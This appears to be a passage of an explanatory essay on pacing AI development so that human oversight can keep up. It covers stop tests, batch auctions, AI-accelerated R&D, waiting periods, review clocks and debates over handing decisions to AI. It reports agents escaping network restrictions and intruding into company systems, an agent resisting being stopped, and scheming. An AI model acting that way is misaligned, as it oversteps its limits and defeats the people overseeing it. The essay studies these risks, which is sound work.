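Changing an agent's goal can also fail, as it did with some of Menon and colleagues' models in 2026. An agent may be easier to stop if stopping counts as an acceptable way to end the task. That would fit Chen and colleagues' results with a tool for handing problems to a person.

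The hotel shouldn't let its agent change the stop mechanism or the permissions it controls. The hotel can test the whole arrangement by planting a harmless fault at an unannounced time and recording when someone notices it, when someone decides to act, and when the agent takes its last action. Some of these tests should interrupt the agent just before it finishes a job, when it has the most to gain from continuing.

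## Whether to slow machines to a human pace

Pacing limits the speed of a process from the start so that people can keep up with it, whereas a stop switch interrupts a fast process once something looks wrong. Good summaries and automated reviewers save people time, but someone weighing a difficult choice still needs minutes, days or months. The process should wait for that judgement if nobody can speed it up and the decision matters enough.

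A pacing rule applies all the time, whereas Schulman's leash makes a single agent wait only at consequential actions, and a trading halt makes a whole market wait only in an emergency.

### Auctions that take away the reward for being first

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a pacing rule for stock exchanges. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, as they arrive. Suppose a trading firm is offering a share at $10.00 when news makes it worth $10.10. The firm tries to cancel its offer while others try to buy at the old price. Whoever is first, even by a millionth of a second, ends up ten cents better off. Firms therefore spend heavily on faster cables and computers, and sellers protect themselves by quoting everyone worse prices.

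Budish and his colleagues studied one such race, between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that follow the same share index. When one price moved, the other briefly lagged. The typical opportunity to profit from this lag lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed.

Their remedy is the frequent batch auction:

1. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders.
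2. At the end of the interval, it adds up how many shares traders want to buy and sell at each price.
3. It finds the price at which the two amounts match, and everyone who trades pays or receives that price.
4. Orders that found no match carry over to the next auction, unless the trader withdraws them.

An order that arrives early in the interval has no priority over one that arrives late. If one firm is faster than another by a time δ and the interval lasts τ, its speed helps only with news that breaks in the last δ of the interval, which is a share δ/τ of all news. For a lead of 0.1 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, the share is one in 1,000. If several firms react in time, they must outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $10.10 and gives the seller most of the ten cents.

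This rule removes the reward for tiny speed advantages, but ten auctions a second are still much too fast for people to follow. A longer interval could also give people time to think. For example, the hotel could collect suppliers' offers until four o'clock each Friday and then compare them. An agent would gain nothing by rushing the manager with terms that get worse every minute, but the hotel would lose any real bargain that expired before the deadline.

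An exchange can impose an interval because it handles every order in its own market, but traders who profit from speed may move to an exchange that still trades continuously.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The pace of AI development is also a joint decision. Developers choose when to train a new model and what to use it for. Governments, outside evaluators and the public can influence those choices only if they learn enough in time. AI systems increasingly affect the pace, because developers use them to build newer systems.

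METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the acceleration of AI R&D there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about that share.

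The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still control the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

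METR also warns that the index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major obstacle to that in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident of this.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also found that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the change is clear only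 when the data include unreleased models. People who relied on public information therefore had outdated information.

Faster development also shortens how long a check stays useful. Suppose outsiders need three months to examine a new generation of models. Their findings apply to the newest models for nine months if the next generation arrives after a year, but for only three months if it arrives after six.

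### A wait before a new model helps build the next

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

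In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better successors without human involvement. A developer that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

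Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model in research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. CEO Dario Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model against theft.

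A waiting period at each new generation of AI would slow development less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such a wait to a forecasting group's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the previous generation of AI, which is only slightly worse.

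As a simplified example, suppose the new model would make research 25% faster than the old one. If the developer keeps using the old model for 60 days, it gets work done that would have taken 60/1.25 = 48 days with the new one, so it loses only 12 days. If the new model made research twice as fast, the loss would be 30 days.

Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal wouldn't gain the year or two that Amodei wanted. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 85 isn't enough and the driver has to stop. He assumes that only six more generations of models may separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case 14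 days for each would total 84 days.

These objections are about how much the wait would postpone superintelligence. The wait could also help if it lets people find a fault in the new model before that model shapes its successor.

### Two published clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want developers to publish two figures for every new generation of models. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review, the scope of which the team set in advance. The review must establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

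Suppose a developer builds a model every 90 days and a single team needs 120 days to check each one. When the team finishes the first review, the second model has already waited 30 days, and the wait grows by another 30 days with each model. The team finishes reviewing the fourth model 210 days after it is ready, and by then the developer has finished the sixth. A second team would stop the queue from growing, but each review would still end 30 days after the next model was ready.

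Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings that carry over into the next generation "review debt". Under their proposal, each developer would publish a rule beforehand about what it must finish before the next consequential step, such as certain tests or the investigation of serious incidents, and would wait until that work was done. They don't require checking to take less time than building, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

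They expect developers to game both clocks. A company could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hardest questions. They therefore want an independent supervisor to keep the clocks, store the raw logs and publish any exception to the rule.

One incident gives a rough idea of how long checking can take. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A 14-day wait would have ended long before the audit, and a 60-day wait at about the same time. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that one case doesn't establish a general ratio between building and checking.

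A developer can publish its clocks without slowing down or asking anyone's permission. But publication alone doesn't make anyone wait, and a developer could lose its lead if it were the only one following a binding rule.

### Whether slow participants survive competition

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wants AI that works at the pace of the people it serves. Tang imagines local AI stewards that each serve one community and have no goals beyond it. A steward would help people work things out with one another, as a coach or facilitator does. Communities would first learn to govern the systems they already have, such as the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, and would move on to more powerful systems only once they had done so successfully.

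An AI safety researcher who goes by plex agrees with the early steps but doubts that such limited stewards would last. Companies earn more from systems with fewer limits, so competition favours whoever hands the most decisions to AI. Suppose one hotel group waits for its manager to approve each contract, while a rival lets its agent sign at once and gets the best rooms, food and prices. The first group must copy the rival or lose business. Each such step looks sensible, but together they can remove people from the important decisions, perhaps within a few years.

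Requiring people to take part might not prevent this. In plex's view, competitors would comply as cheaply as they could. The rival hotel group, for example, might pay someone to press "approve" all night. Hiding how far a company has gone would also cost much less than detecting it.

Tang's counterexample is Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out such chemicals under the Montreal Protocol before the alternatives were commercially viable at scale, and the deadline pushed companies to develop them. But plex considers the comparison weak because replacing Freon cost companies little, and nobody has held back a technology as valuable as AI.

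Both accept that limits last only if someone can stop those who break them. They differ mainly on how many of the large players have to cooperate for enforcement to work. Another approach, used in batch auctions, is to change the rules so that being faster no longer gives an advantage. That is easier in a market with a central operator than in a race to develop AI.

### The case for handing decisions to AI

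If people judge too slowly, another option is to let AI systems decide instead. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a personal essay that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote while visiting the research organisation Forethought, argues for this. The blogger claims that AI systems could eventually make better decisions than people because developers can give them better characters and because they will be more intelligent and faster. The blogger also argues that keeping people in control would be dangerous, because advanced technology may create threats that require a response before even the quickest person could decide on one.

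The proposal doesn't apply to today's AI systems, which Bentham's Bulldog considers too inconsistent. People would first need strong evidence that the systems weren't secretly pursuing other aims. The systems would also have to be good at moral reasoning, keep stable preferences and remain willing to change their values for good reasons. They would prove themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advise people on major decisions before taking over most of those decisions.

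One objection is that even a benevolent dictator takes away people's say in their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that on many plausible views, only the quality of decisions matters, not who makes them. People already leave most political decisions to elected representatives, and few object that children can't vote. No one would want people who know nothing about cancer to vote on which treatments to develop. A compromise could leave people in charge of the solar system while AI systems decided how to use the rest of space.

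### What a safe handover would require

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more worried about the handover of decisions from people to AI. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood calls this "deferring", the reverse of an agent deferring to its principal. Redwood expects human decision-making to become increasingly uncompetitive as AI improves. In a full handover, AI systems would do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage outside threats and make strategic decisions.

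Redwood Research sets out what would have to be true for this to go well:

- The AI systems must not be scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while pursuing their own.
- They must do good work on vague, open-ended problems where people can't check the results.
- They must continue to accept correction from a group of people or a human institution.
- They must make their successors at least as trustworthy and wise as themselves.

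The last condition matters because the first systems needn't be perfect if each generation improves the next. Redwood Research thinks something like this is possible but is unsure how hard it would be. It recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than necessary, since more capable ones are harder to align and check. Even these barely capable systems might run more than 30 times as fast as people.

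The new systems would also need a lead over less careful competitors to have time to work on safety. Redwood Research guesses that, after a good start, a lead of about a month would give them a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. No experiment supports this guess, and it assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming and misleading test results.

Redwood Research considers a rushed handover to AI extremely risky and would accept one only if people can't get more time. It says more time would be "highly preferable" and doesn't treat AI's speed as a reason to hurry. It also wants people to keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Bentham's Bulldog would leave most of those questions to AI.

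### Where the two sides part

Slowing AI development can delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But his waiting period applies only to using a new model to build the next one, so doctors could still use the models they have. The forecast that makes the waiting period look weak also suggests it would do little harm, because any cures that depend on superintelligence would arrive only 126 days later. A pause of many years, which Häggström's argument might require, would delay them far more.

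The cost also depends on what rivals do. Suppose that waiting cuts a careful developer's chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 4%, that a less careful rival would have a 15% chance, and that only the leader can cause one. If x is the chance that waiting lets the rival take the lead, the total risk is

4% × (1 − x) + 15% × x

This is below 5% only if x is less than 1 in 11. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if the rival is far enough behind, and people who agree about everything else may still disagree about that. If both developers have to wait, the careful one keeps its lead and the risk falls to 4%.

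A common pace needs rules that outsiders can verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when it planned to start training or whether it keeps to its 14 days. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Evaluators inside the company could check much of this, as Amodei suggests in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised.

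Agreement between countries is harder still. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after the September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have checked each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. But a developer's use of a model in its own research is much easier to hide from inspectors than missiles are.

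Better verification wouldn't settle the disagreement about the value of human participation. If people have a right to shape their own future, better decisions by AI can't fully make up for losing that right. If participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions, it becomes less valuable as AI improves. Even then, permanently handing power to AI differs from electing representatives, because voters can remove a bad government at the next election. People who gave up power permanently couldn't correct mistakes this way, or reverse the decision to give it up.

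Both sides want evidence of trustworthiness before a handover, but they disagree about how soon it could be available. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that people will be able to verify alignment fairly soon after advanced AI arrives. Ordinary testing may not be enough, because a long record of good low-stakes decisions is weak evidence of how an AI will handle a rare decision with much more at stake, especially if nobody can tell whether that decision was right.

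People can hand some tasks to AI while keeping control of others, and take a task back if the results are poor. Redwood Research expects this kind of partial handover to be important well before any full handover. It defines a full handover as one in which people would no longer be in control if the AI were seriously misaligned, so they would need to find out beforehand whether it is.
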